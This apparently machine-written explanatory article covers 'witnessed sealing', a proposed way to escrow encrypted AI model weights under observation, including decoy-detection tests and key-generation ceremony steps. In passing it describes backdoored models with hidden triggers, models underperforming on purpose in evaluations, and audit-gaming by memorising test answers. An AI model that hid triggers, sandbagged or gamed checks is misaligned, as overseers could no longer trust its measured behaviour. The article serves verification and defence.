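# Witnessed sealing and chain of custody for AI weights encrypted into escrow

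## What witnessed sealing is and what problem it answers

Witnessed sealing is a proposed procedure for placing an encrypted artificial intelligence (AI) model in escrow. The company that owns the model, the developer, encrypts it in a scripted session. Witnesses attend for the beneficiaries, the states or bodies to which the developer has promised use of the model under agreed conditions. They watch the encryption, write down what happens and then help guard the encrypted model. The procedure borrows from the ceremonies at which internet bodies generate important cryptographic keys, and from the seals and cameras that nuclear inspectors leave behind between visits.

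The beneficiary of an escrow deposit wants the model to be available if its supplier, or its supplier's government, withdraws the service. The developer wants nobody to run or copy the model before then. Encryption addresses the developer's concern but leaves the beneficiary with a file it cannot read.

### Why an encrypted file proves nothing about its contents

The developer would deposit the model's weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. A state that copied the weights files onto suitable hardware could run the model without anyone's permission. Developers guard these files closely. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, points out that many of a model's safeguards are in the weights, so a thief could remove them and pass on an unrestricted version.

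Encryption uses a key, which is a secret number, to turn readable data (the plaintext) into an unreadable file (the ciphertext). Nobody can feasibly reverse the encryption without the key. If the key is 256 bits long, someone who held only the ciphertext would face 2^256 possible keys. *CryptoTensors* (2025), which describes an encrypted file format for language models, sets the standard that an adversary with the whole file and no key should be unable to recover anything meaningful from it or use the model in any way.

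A good cipher produces output that no practical test can tell from random bits, so a beneficiary without the key can't check what the developer encrypted. Let W be the weights of a frontier model, V the weights of a much weaker one and R a string of random noise, all padded to the same length, and let K be the key. Without K, the beneficiary can't tell Enc(K, W), Enc(K, V) and Enc(K, R) apart. The beneficiary can measure the size of the file and read the label on the drive, but the developer controls both. This is a property of ordinary encryption and isn't specific to AI.

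A beneficiary could check the ciphertext by asking for the key and decrypting it, but would then have the model, which defeats the purpose of the escrow. Testing the model through the developer's online service doesn't help much, because it shows that the developer has a good model but not that the ciphertext contains it.

Hashes solve part of the problem. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing even one weight among a trillion produces a different hash. A commitment is a published value that binds its author to particular data without revealing the data. A developer that publishes the hash of its weights in March cannot pass off another file as the same one in October. Designers of AI systems already use both. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), protected hardware hashes the weights and signs the hash to certify which model ran. *VRMaaS*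 (2026), a scheme for checking the models that score other models' answers, ties each proof to a registered commitment, so a provider cannot compute with one set of weights and attach the proof to another.

For an escrow deposit, though, a file's hash is only as informative as our knowledge of what the file contained when it was hashed. A hash of the ciphertext can show ten years later that nobody has altered the ciphertext, but it would show the same if the ciphertext had been noise from the start. If the developer merely announces a hash of the plaintext, outsiders can't check that it matches the encrypted file until someone decrypts that file.

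Escrow is a deposit under conditions that fix when the holder releases it and to whom. For example, a software firm may deposit its source code with an agent who will give it to customers if the firm fails. Access to encrypted weights depends on access to the key, which is usually split into key shares, a set number of which can rebuild it. With five shares and a threshold of three, no two holders can open the deposit, and losing two shares does no harm. *TRUST* (2026), a design for auditing AI services, distributes keys this way so that a colluding minority cannot obtain them. Splitting the key also creates a further risk for the beneficiary, because even an intact ciphertext is useless if the shares belong to a different key.

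### The cut-off of June 2026

A state might take on the work of witnessed sealing if it doubts that it can rely on buying access to a model over the internet. Some commentators had such doubts before the summer of 2026. Leicht argued in *Cut Off* that security concerns, limited computing power and US government involvement would together make frontier AI scarce and selectively available. In June 2026, a US order tested the prediction about government involvement.

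The models came from the US developer Anthropic. Its Project Glasswing gives selected organisations an AI model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, so that they can repair their own systems first. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries. The model on offer was Claude Mythos Preview. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access. A week later Anthropic released two successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

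On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to both new models by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer but kept its other models available. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Washington approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted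 the controls on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

In June, ENISA probably lost the prospect of access to Mythos 5 more than a working tool. Anthropic did not release the model until 9 June, and on 30 June it was still negotiating with the US government over wider access for its international Glasswing partners. On 1 July, the European Commission stated that Anthropic's invitation to ENISA "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", as quoted in MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA began testing about three months after the original offer, and attributes the delay partly to the US order and partly to long bargaining over the nature and scope of access. These reports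 conflict with a popular account, also given in Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey's *Access is Not Safety*, that European bodies gained Mythos 5 on 2 June, lost it ten days later and got it back on 1 July.

The corrected story still gives a state reason to worry. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the Commerce Secretary kept the option of reimposing the restrictions, and that some European lawmakers spoke of a "kill switch". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence institute RUSI, concludes that the United States can cut allied users off from a frontier model overnight. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey conclude that mid-sized economies should build frontier models together. Leicht proposes that allies offer American firms cheap power for data centres in return for contractual guarantees of access. A firm that broke its guarantee would lose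 the electricity supply to an expensive data centre.

Escrow is a different remedy. Neither Leicht nor Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey propose it, and the argument for it here is inferred from these events. A deposit would not just discourage withdrawal, as a contract does, but leave the beneficiary with a copy of the model afterward, provided that the ciphertext and enough key shares were out of reach of the government that ordered the withdrawal. This would be hard to arrange, because a government that can forbid access can presumably also forbid the deposit if it acts in time. The beneficiary would also need its own hardware. Escrow could guarantee a minimum level of capability but would hardly keep the beneficiary at the frontier, because escrowed weights would fall behind with each new release, just as ENISA had to do without version 5.1 when it finally got Mythos 5.

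### Trusting the making of the file

Witnessed sealing is for cases where nobody can check the contents of a ciphertext after encryption. The contents are checked beforehand, and the beneficiary's own witnesses watch the encryption, so the beneficiary can trust the ciphertext without anyone reading what is inside. Election observers similarly look into an empty ballot box, watch an official lock it and stay beside it all day, which lets them vouch for the box without reading the votes.

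A chip could in principle take over part of the witness's work through attestation, a signed statement about what software it is running. Commercial clouds already offer this. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a substantial, though narrowing, gap between today's attestation and a kind that would withstand a state with physical access to the machine, so human witnesses are still needed for now.

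The witnesses' observation is of little use unless something connects the file they saw to the file that a beneficiary opens years later. Most of the vocabulary for that connection comes from nuclear safeguards, the inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

A tamper-indicating seal leaves lasting evidence if someone opens the item it seals, such as a case of storage drives, but it does not keep anyone out. Containment means the physical barriers around an item, such as the case and the vault. Surveillance means watching those barriers between inspections, mostly by camera. Inspectors use these measures together to preserve continuity of knowledge, the unbroken assurance that an item is still the one they checked earlier. The chain of custody is the documented sequence of who held the item, where, and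 under what protection, so any unexplained period, such as a weekend in a warehouse, shows up as a gap.

Custody methods used for uranium carry over imperfectly to files, because anyone with access to a file can copy it without leaving a trace on the original. Extra copies of the ciphertext are useful backups for the beneficiary and do the developer little harm while the key stays safe, so custody of the ciphertext mainly has to prevent substitution and loss. Copying key shares is more dangerous, because someone who secretly copied enough of them could open the deposit early.

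### How far the idea has got

As of December 2026, there is no known public case of a developer sealing AI weights in front of a beneficiary's witnesses, and no known paper devoted to the procedure. Much has been written about verifying international AI agreements, but that work applies seals, cameras and inspectors mainly to chips, data centres and the computations inside them. Hardware is the focus because it is easier to track than weights, which fit on a few drives. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that high-end chips are easier to account for than data or algorithms because they are specialised and take up a lot of room.

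Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to ensure that declared chips do not leave. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes tamper-proof cameras on chips and cites the IAEA's practice as precedent. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI*, proposes a chain of custody with random audits, again for chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that IAEA-grade cameras are not commercially available and looks for a substitute among off-the-shelf products. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for counterparts to 24 of the agency's tools in model development and in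 computing hardware. The counterpart to the itemised list of nuclear material at a facility is a list of the hardware in a data centre, which Krawec rates as hard to realise while no central body exists to demand such lists.

Where this literature deals with weights, it is mostly about keeping them inside a data centre or identifying them. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to stop weights leaving a data centre, and then closely monitoring it. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), likewise says that monitoring every copy of a deployed AI may be feasible if developers can secure the weights in a small number of places. Scher and Thiergart also want protected hardware to show that the model being evaluated is the one in use, which resembles the beneficiary's question about what went into the file. Baker and colleagues consider encrypted storage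 in a physically secure data centre, but for training data and users' prompts that a verifier may need later.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) come closer to the subject in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They treat transfers of knowledge and transfers of resources between states as two separate families of agreements, and they count access to AI systems as a resource. They also discuss the authenticity of what a state shares and the pairing of a device with an encrypted model. In their view, the main limit on transfers in general is whether the receiving state can show that it will not use what it receives against the giver. In witnessed sealing, the giver also has to show that what it provides is authentic.

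Three further works each describe part of the mechanism. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which chips encrypt the weights during training so that the model is unusable outside authorised environments unless an oversight body grants the key. Its structure resembles escrow, but it is meant to hold deployment back, whereas an escrow deposit is meant to make later use possible. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of controls for protecting models, requires large transfers out of a secure weight enclave to travel on encrypted physical media with appropriate physical safeguards. A sealed deposit would probably leave the building in a similar way. *AI Security Priorities* proposes secure weight modules, hardware that protects weights physically, and notes that such custody could give states a basis for verifiable commitments about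 deployment and access. Of all these passages, this one comes closest to witnessed sealing, but it relies on the hardware and does not describe witnesses watching an encryption.

### What a beneficiary has to believe

A beneficiary that accepts a sealed deposit must believe three separate things. If any of them is false, the file will be unreadable but look normal until someone needs it. If the risks are independent, a beneficiary that is 90 per cent sure of each can be only about 73 per cent sure of the deposit.

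It must believe that the plaintext at the start of the session is the promised model, complete and in working order, and not an older version or one that the developer has quietly weakened. Witnesses cannot establish this by watching the encryption, because they cannot tell how well a model performs from the numbers on a screen.

It must believe that the developer's equipment encrypted the file correctly. This means that the ciphertext came from that plaintext, under the key whose shares the holders carried away, that nothing was swapped inside the machine, and that no fault will make decryption fail. The witnesses depend for this on computers that they may not have chosen and whose inner workings they cannot see.

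It must also believe that the ciphertext and the key shares are still the ones produced in the session. A witness who kept an authentic copy of the ciphertext's hash can check the ciphertext at any time by hashing it again, so seals and cameras are mainly needed to prevent its loss and to cover any time before it was first hashed. The shares are harder to check, because a holder who shows a share to prove it is genuine also reveals it.

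## How a witness can know that the right model goes in

If the witnesses watch a flawless sealing of last year's model under this year's name, the beneficiary gets last year's model, very well sealed.

The beneficiary's three beliefs about a deposit amount to four premises, from which a conclusion follows:

1. The input file holds the promised model.
2. The equipment encrypted that file, and no other, under a key K.
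3. The key shares that the holders took away can rebuild K.
4. The ciphertext and shares that someone opens later are the ones from the session.
5. Therefore, whoever opens the deposit will obtain the promised model.

Watching the session supports premises 2 and 3, as far as the witnesses can trust the equipment, and guarding the results supports premise 4. Neither supports premise 1, because a session with a decoy would look the same to the witnesses as one with the real weights. A beneficiary that was 60 per cent sure beforehand that the file held the real weights should still be 60 per cent sure afterwards.

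Evidence for premise 1 has to come from outside the session. The witnesses need something they already have reason to believe is the promised model, and a way to compare the input file with it. Arms-control inspectors have the same problem when they need a genuine warhead to compare others with. No known paper explains how to do this for deposited AI weights, but research on monitoring data centres and auditing AI services suggests three methods.

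### Taking the weights from a working server

A developer runs a popular model on many servers at once. The witnesses could ask for a list of the servers answering paying customers, pick one at random and copy the weights from it. To be sure of handing over a decoy, the developer would have to run the decoy on every server, and all its customers would get the worse model.

If the developer puts the decoy on a fraction q of its servers, a single draw will pick a server with the decoy with probability q. The witnesses can make this deception much less likely to succeed by drawing k servers, hashing the weights on each and requiring all the hashes to match. The developer then succeeds only if every server drawn has the decoy, which has a probability of about q^k. With decoys on half the servers and ten draws, that is about one in a thousand. If the draws include both real and decoy servers,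 the hashes will differ and expose the attempt.

The closest published design is probably in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, where Cankaya proposes a way to monitor data centres under a treaty. Devices on the network cables hash everything that passes, the data centre's owner keeps the readable records, and an inspector later demands a few of them at random. Cankaya argues that this deters a state that wants to cheat unnoticed, because being caught even once would expose it. The same reasoning should apply to a developer whose business depends on its reputation.

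The weak point is that the developer supplies the list. It could set aside a small group of servers, load them with the decoy and send them just enough customer traffic to look busy. It could also swap the weights between the draw and the copying, or set up the server's software to output a different file. If a large model is spread over several machines, the witnesses need the weights from all of them.

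Many developers would also refuse to let outsiders copy their most valuable file from a live system. The witnesses could instead take only hashes from the servers, so that no weights leave them, and let the developer bring the input file from its own vault. If the hashes match, the input file is identical to the one on the servers.

### Asking both copies the same questions

A lighter test needs only the input file, a computer to run it on and a customer account with the public service. The witnesses write a set of prompts, send them to both the model in the input file and the public service, and compare the answers. The computer must have no network connection, or it could pass the prompts to the real model and display the replies. Trusting the computer in other respects is a separate problem.

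Researchers have developed tests of this kind for customers who suspect that a company is selling them a cheaper model than it advertises. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave a different distribution of answers from Meta's released weights. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests models on facts at the edge of their knowledge, where even their mistakes are repeatable. It detected all 155 attempted substitutions and wrongly rejected none of 16 genuine services. One audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67. *AgentProv* (2026) compares the software tools that models choose to use, and it distinguished all 630 pairs of models in its experiments.

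These audits test a service against a trusted reference model. The witnesses would instead use the service as the trusted reference and test the file against it. The same statistics apply, but a developer is a more dangerous opponent than a reseller. A reseller that wants to save money will use whatever cheap model is available, whereas a developer could build a decoy specifically to pass the test.

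### Why identical models give different answers

The comparison is not trivial because a model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even when the operator switches off the deliberate randomness in its choice of words. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. In arithmetic with three significant figures, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 gives 1.00, because each small number disappears in the rounding, but 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) gives 1.01.

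A chip that runs a language model does many such sums in parallel. Their order depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of requests it is handling at once. The resulting differences are tiny, but the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one it picks. Everything after that token may then differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers.

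Engineers can now remove much of this variation. In September 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab published routines that add numbers in the same order however many requests a chip is handling. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), 1,000 runs with these routines gave identical results, but throughput fell by about 61.5 per cent. *LLM-42* (2026) reduces this slowdown by checking answers afterwards and redoing the parts that don't match. *BlockLock* (2026) guarantees identical results by fixing the shape of the calculation, but only within one combination of hardware and software.

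The witnesses' computer may well have different chips from the developer's servers. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents routines for a model's linear layers, which do most of its arithmetic. These routines gave identical bits on three generations of NVIDIA chips in all seven test cases. The rest of the model still runs on ordinary routines, whose results could in principle differ between chips.

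Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, leaves the service as it is and records the conditions instead. Ordinary software repeated its results exactly, with a few exceptions, once five things were the same:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- the division of work among chips
- the software versions
- the number of requests in the batch

The exceptions were some compressed models whose software adds partial sums in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates several NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor. For a small model, it reproduced the chips' results bit for bit.

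This could give the witnesses a yes or no answer. The developer would record the conditions under which its service answered a prompt, along with a hash of an internal result from late in the calculation. The witnesses would run the input file under the same conditions and compare hashes. A decoy would have practically no chance of matching. The witnesses would need the developer's cooperation, because public services mostly return only text. They might also need several kinds of hardware, because Cankaya's program imitates only NVIDIA chips, and InfoQ (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that it also runs Claude on chips from Amazon and Google.

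Karvonen and colleagues offer a method that tolerates small numerical differences. A model gives each possible token i a score s_i. The service adds a random number g_i, multiplied by a temperature setting T, and picks the token with the highest total:

z_i = s_i + T × g_i

Anyone who knows the seed, the starting value that generated the random numbers, can compute the same totals from another copy of the model. Let a be the token that the service chose and b the token that the copy prefers. The gap z_b − z_a is zero if a and b are the same token and small if they differ because of a near tie, but it tends to be larger if the service ran a different model. In the experiments, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, the method almost always detected a model that had only four bits per weight. At a temperature of zero the random numbers have no effect and the seed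 isn't needed, so the witnesses could run this test as ordinary customers if the service lets them choose the temperature.

The evidence is weaker when the witnesses do not control the settings. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that a standard test detected the compressed version of a smaller model less than 20 per cent of the time. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for the many legitimate ways of serving a model. In 13 of the 16 settings tested, it still detected, at least 69 per cent of the time, a service that swapped one answer in ten. The witnesses' task is easier in one respect, because a decoy file would produce all of the answers rather than a tenth of them.

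### Why the prompts must be new

A developer that knew the prompts in advance could train a weak model to memorise the strong model's answers. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that this kind of cheating works. It examines schemes in which a company proves cryptographically to an auditor that a secret model is accurate or fair, and shows that a company could certify a model at over 99 per cent accuracy on a known set of audit data even though the model scored under 30 per cent on fresh samples of the same kind.

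The attacker put every audit case in the training data with its correct answer, then surrounded each one with slightly altered cases that had wrong answers. A model honestly trained on this data was right about the audit cases and wrong almost everywhere else. The cryptography worked as designed and correctly certified the model's performance on the audit set. Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes and found that six were at least partly open to such attacks.

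The dramatic figures come from decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. The attack was weaker against a neural network, which averaged 88.8 per cent on the audit data and 69.8 per cent on other data. Luck and colleagues did not test a language model, but language models can memorise a great deal of text, and a gap of 19 percentage points would be enough to pass off an inferior model.

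In their remedy, the company first commits to its model, the auditor then draws the test cases at random, and only then does the company prove how the model performs on them. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most t and accepts any model whose measured error is at most t + δ. With n random cases, a model whose true error exceeds t + 2δ passes with probability at most 2e^(−2nδ²). For 10,000 cases and a δ of 0.02, this probability is less than one in a thousand.

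In a sealing session, the developer would hand over the hash of the input file before the witnesses unsealed their prompts. The witnesses would use each prompt only once, because the developer may keep whatever passes through its service. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on private reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would keep the prompts for 30 days, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*.

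New prompts don't help if the developer can recognise who is asking. The developer could route prompts from the witnesses' accounts to a server that runs the decoy, and the decoy in the session would then match what the witnesses took to be the public service. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that a company could alter its model's answers for a single person and that outsiders would find this very hard to detect. The witnesses should send their prompts through accounts the developer can't link to them, mixed in with ordinary traffic. They should also collect some of the answers before the developer knows the date of the session.

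### Checking the file against an earlier commitment

The developer could instead publish a commitment to the weights when it finishes training or releases the model. At the session, the witnesses hash the input file and check that the hash matches the commitment. This takes minutes and also works for a model that the public has never used.

Developers can strengthen the commitment with a digital signature. They compute the signature from the hash with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Signing a model this way shows that the holder of the key approved this exact file. A developer could still sign a decoy, but the signature would be lasting evidence against the developer.

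If a developer committed to a file in March, say, the beneficiary still has to ask why that file should be the promised model. The early date helps, because a developer that had no deposit in mind in March had little reason to prepare a decoy. But a developer planning to cheat could commit to two files and later present whichever suited it, so a public register would have to accept only one commitment for each named release.

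Cankaya suggests a rule under which developers commit to every saved version of a model, during training and afterwards, with at least one independent body. A decoy would then need a plausible training history of its own. Scher and Thiergart describe how a verifier could check such a history by repeating parts of the training and comparing the hash of the resulting weights with that of the weights in use. This requires training to be exactly repeatable. Some common training routines are not, because they add numbers in an unpredictable order, but according to Cankaya frontier developers already prefer repeatable alternatives.

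The developer could also use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to prove that an answer from the public service came from the committed weights, without revealing the weights. This would work very well if it were faster. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that one such system would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights. Today's frontier models are probably far larger.

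Hashing a few working servers takes far fewer resources and makes the commitment considerably more convincing. If the hash from March, the hashes from randomly drawn servers and the hash of the input file all match, a cheating developer must have planned the decoy in March and served it to customers ever since, which would make the decoy, for most purposes, the real product.

Scher and Thiergart note that developers often change a model after outside evaluators see it and before customers get it. The earlier hash then no longer matches. They propose tamper-proof records of changes that could show whether one model is a slightly modified version of another. Without such records, the developer needs a new commitment for each version, and the beneficiary has to decide which version it was promised.

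### When "the model" is several files, or has no public

We have assumed so far that the promised model is a single file that customers use, but commercial services are often more complicated. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them for each question. Smaller versions take over when a customer reaches a usage limit. Someone who picked a server at random from such a service might copy the wrong component, and someone who compared the sealed model's answers with the service's would be comparing one model with a mixture.

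Fable 5 shows how badly this could mislead the witnesses. When Anthropic launched it, safety filters sent flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, but the effect was much greater in some subjects. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored about 93 per cent on a test of graduate-level science with help from Opus 4.8, and about 56 per cent if testers counted every refusal as a failure. On such questions, the genuine weights running without filters could easily seem to be the wrong model when compared with the public service.

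In that case users could at least find out that another model had answered. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's original plan for requests about developing frontier AI. Fable 5 would still answer, but invisible measures would make its answers less effective. Forethought reports that Anthropic reversed this after public criticism and now openly switches to Opus 4.8. Witnesses can avoid the known interventions by asking about history or accounting, but they can't avoid interventions that nobody has disclosed.

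Many services also run quantised models, which store each weight with fewer bits to save memory and time. If the developer deposits the full-precision weights, their hash will not match that of the quantised weights on a server. If quantisation follows a fixed recipe, the witnesses can apply it to the input file and compare the hash of the result with the server's. A match shows that the input file agrees with the served model up to rounding. No such recipe exists for a distilled model, a smaller one that the developer trained on the larger model's answers. If the public uses only the distilled model, that model's answers are poor evidence about the larger one.

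The escrow agreement should therefore list files and not just name the product. The list might include the full-precision weights, any quantised versions, the router and the filters, each with its own hash.

Models that the developer keeps to itself are even harder to verify, because witnesses can't select servers that are handling paying customers' requests or compare the model's answers with public ones. The developer's staff may use the model on internal servers, but witnesses have little chance of confirming that the work on those servers is real. Witnesses could test the model in the input file on new problems to see whether it performs as well as the developer promised. A good result would show that the file holds a strong model, which may be all the beneficiary wants, but not that it is the developer's best model.

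A restricted model sometimes has a public relative, such as Fable 5 for Mythos 5. Witnesses at a sealing of Mythos 5 could compare the two models on subjects that the filters don't cover. For a model with no public relative, the best reference is an early commitment, preferably backed by a partial repeat of the training.

### What the right file leaves open

Even if premise 1 is true, the model may have hidden flaws. A developer, or an intruder during training, could teach a model to behave normally until it encounters a particular phrase or date, and then give bad advice or stop working. If the public version has the same flaw, the file will still pass, because all three methods test only whether it matches its reference.

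Testing more prompts would hardly help. If a fraction p of prompts sets off the flaw, the probability that k random prompts reveal it is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a trigger that occurs in one prompt in a million, 10,000 prompts have about a 1 per cent chance of finding it. A long secret password used as a trigger would almost certainly never turn up by chance. Luck and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover this case either, because it concerns average performance on the kind of prompts that the auditor draws.

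Tests can also underestimate a model. Scher and Thiergart warn that evaluators may fail to bring out a model's full abilities, and that the developer may deliberately make the model underperform or the model may do so itself. They think it may be impossible to rule this out for sufficiently advanced systems. This should concern a beneficiary that has to run the model safely, though it may matter little to one that fears getting too weak a model.

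Finally, the right weights don't guarantee a good service. Karvonen and colleagues report that when several companies offered the openly released model Kimi K2, some of their versions were only 61 to 72 per cent similar to a reference version in how they used software tools. The companies' set-ups evidently made a large difference, whether through faulty software or cost-cutting. A beneficiary that opens a deposit after several years, without the developer's help, could do worse. The deposit would also need to include the developer's software and settings, and a set of prompts with correct answers to show whether the model is running properly.

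## The sealing session, from key generation to sealed storage

Once the witnesses are satisfied that the input file holds the promised model, the file must be encrypted and the key split into shares in a way that lets the witnesses vouch for both the ciphertext and the shares. There is no published script for this, so the procedure described here is a reconstruction from standard practice in cryptography and in the custody of sensitive items. Two of the sources, on encrypting and signing model files, deal with AI weights, while the papers on encryption deal with files of any kind. The way the steps fit together is inferred.

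The parties agree on a script, search the room, generate a key, encrypt the weights, record the hashes, split the key, wipe the machines and seal the drives, in that order.

### The script and the room

Both sides agree on the script in advance, down to the commands the operator will type, much as internet bodies do for their key ceremonies. The operator is one of the developer's employees, because the developer won't let anyone else handle the plaintext. Another person reads out each step and a third keeps the log. The witnesses follow along on printed copies and write the time and their initials beside each line.

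The record consists of several copies of one document, filled in by people with opposed interests. If a drive fails or a command gives an error, the operator stops, and everyone writes down the same account before going on. An extra command that starts a different program would stand out as a departure from the script, and so would an honest mistake, such as encrypting a test file left in the folder.

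The room starts empty except for tables, and both sides search it. The witnesses look for a concealed computer, a network cable or spare drives, any of which could help the developer bring in a ciphertext prepared earlier. The developer looks for cameras and recording devices. A 256-bit key is only 64 hexadecimal characters long, so one photograph of a screen could reveal it, and the script should never display it. Phones and watches stay outside. The machines and drives then come in one at a time while the log-keeper notes their serial numbers, and nothing leaves without an entry in the log.

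Witnesses can learn what is in the room by searching it thoroughly, but they can't learn from the search whether the machines work as they appear to. A tampered machine could show the scripted steps on its screen while doing something else internally.

### Making a key that neither side chose

If the developer chose the key alone, the witnesses couldn't tell whether the ciphertext was new. The developer could have encrypted a decoy a week earlier. The machine would then show a progress bar for a quarter of an hour and write out the old file. The developer also has reason to be wary, because a random-number generator supplied by the beneficiaries could produce a key that they already know. Both sides should therefore contribute to the key:

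1. The developer and the witnesses each generate a random 256-bit number in private. Call these numbers r_D and r_B.
2. Each side hashes its number and reads out the hash, and everyone writes both hashes down.
3. Only then does each side enter its number into the encrypting machine, out of the other's sight. The machine checks each number against its hash.
4. The machine computes the key K = r_D ⊕ r_B. The symbol ⊕ means comparing the numbers bit by bit and writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree.

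K is random if at least one of the numbers is random and independent of the other. Whatever r_D is, each possible r_B gives a different K, so if every r_B is equally likely, every K is too. The method works with any number of contributors, as long as at least one is honest.

The hashes in step 2 prevent whoever enters a number last from forcing a particular key. Suppose the developer has prepared a decoy encrypted under a key K*, and the machine secretly shows the developer r_B. Without the hashes, the developer could enter r_D = K* ⊕ r_B, and the result would be K*. The developer can't change r_D once its hash is in the log.

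The hashes don't reveal the numbers, because nobody can try 2^256 possibilities. If a witness rolled a die only 20 times, the number would have about 52 bits of randomness, and a rack of graphics chips could find it by trying every possibility. A hundred rolls give slightly more than 256 bits, and the witness doesn't have to trust any electronics.

The log keeps the two hashes but not the numbers, since anyone with both numbers could compute K. Both sides burn their paper notes in front of each other once the session's tests are complete. If either side refuses to enter its number, both sides start again with new numbers and the log records the reason.

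### Encrypting two terabytes

The machine should use authenticated encryption, which both hides data and detects changes to it. Bozhko, in *Properties of Authenticated Encryption with Associated Data (AEAD) Algorithms*, gives the usual definition. Encryption takes four inputs:

- a secret key K
- a nonce N, which is a number that the user must never use twice with the same key
- associated data A, which the method protects against changes but does not hide
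- the plaintext P

Encryption outputs a ciphertext C, which normally includes a short check value called a tag. Decryption takes K, N, A and C and returns either P or an error. If a drive corrupts one byte over ten years, the beneficiary gets an error instead of a subtly damaged model. The most common method is AES-GCM, which combines the AES cipher with a way of computing the tag.

For example, a model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill a 2-terabyte (TB) file. These round figures are assumed, but the size is realistic. Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in January 2026, has about 1 trillion parameters.

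AES-GCM can't encrypt a 2,000-gigabyte (GB) file as a single message. It numbers the 16-byte blocks of a message with a 32-bit counter, which limits each message to 2^36 − 32 bytes, or about 68.7 GB (Kampanakis, Halevi and colleagues, 2025, *Blockcipher-Based Key Commitment for Nonce-Derived Schemes*). The machine therefore needs to split the file into at least 30 segments. At 2 GB per second, one pass through the file takes about 17 minutes.

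Splitting the file makes new errors possible. A machine could leave out segment 17 or write segment 4 twice, and because each segment has its own tag, every segment on the drive would still decrypt without an error. The script can put the session's name and a label such as "segment 17 of 30" in each segment's associated data, so that whoever opens the deposit can check whether all 30 are present and in order.

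The segment's number can also serve as its nonce. The key is new and encrypts nothing else, so no nonce repeats under it. Fixing the nonces in the script also prevents a doctored machine from leaking the key through them. AES-GCM nonces normally have 96 bits, so 30 random ones would contain 2,880 bits, enough to hold the whole key.

Bozhko's definition makes encryption deterministic, so the same four inputs always give the same ciphertext. A second machine from another supplier could repeat the encryption with the same key and should produce the same 30 segments, bit for bit. If the hashes match, fraud could go undetected only if both machines had produced the same false ciphertext. This check takes another 17 minutes and requires the developer to expose the weights to a second machine.

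The machine should hash and encrypt the input in the same pass. Otherwise, someone could rig the drive to supply the real weights for hashing and a decoy for encryption. If the hash is wrong at the end, the operator discards the ciphertext.

*CryptoTensors* instead encrypts each tensor, a table of weights that forms one part of the model, under its own random key, and then encrypts all those keys under a master key. A list of the tensors' names and dimensions stays readable at the front of the file, protected by a digital signature. A beneficiary could use this list to count the model's parameters. But the list would also reveal much about the model's design, and the beneficiary would have to trust the developer that it matches the encrypted contents.

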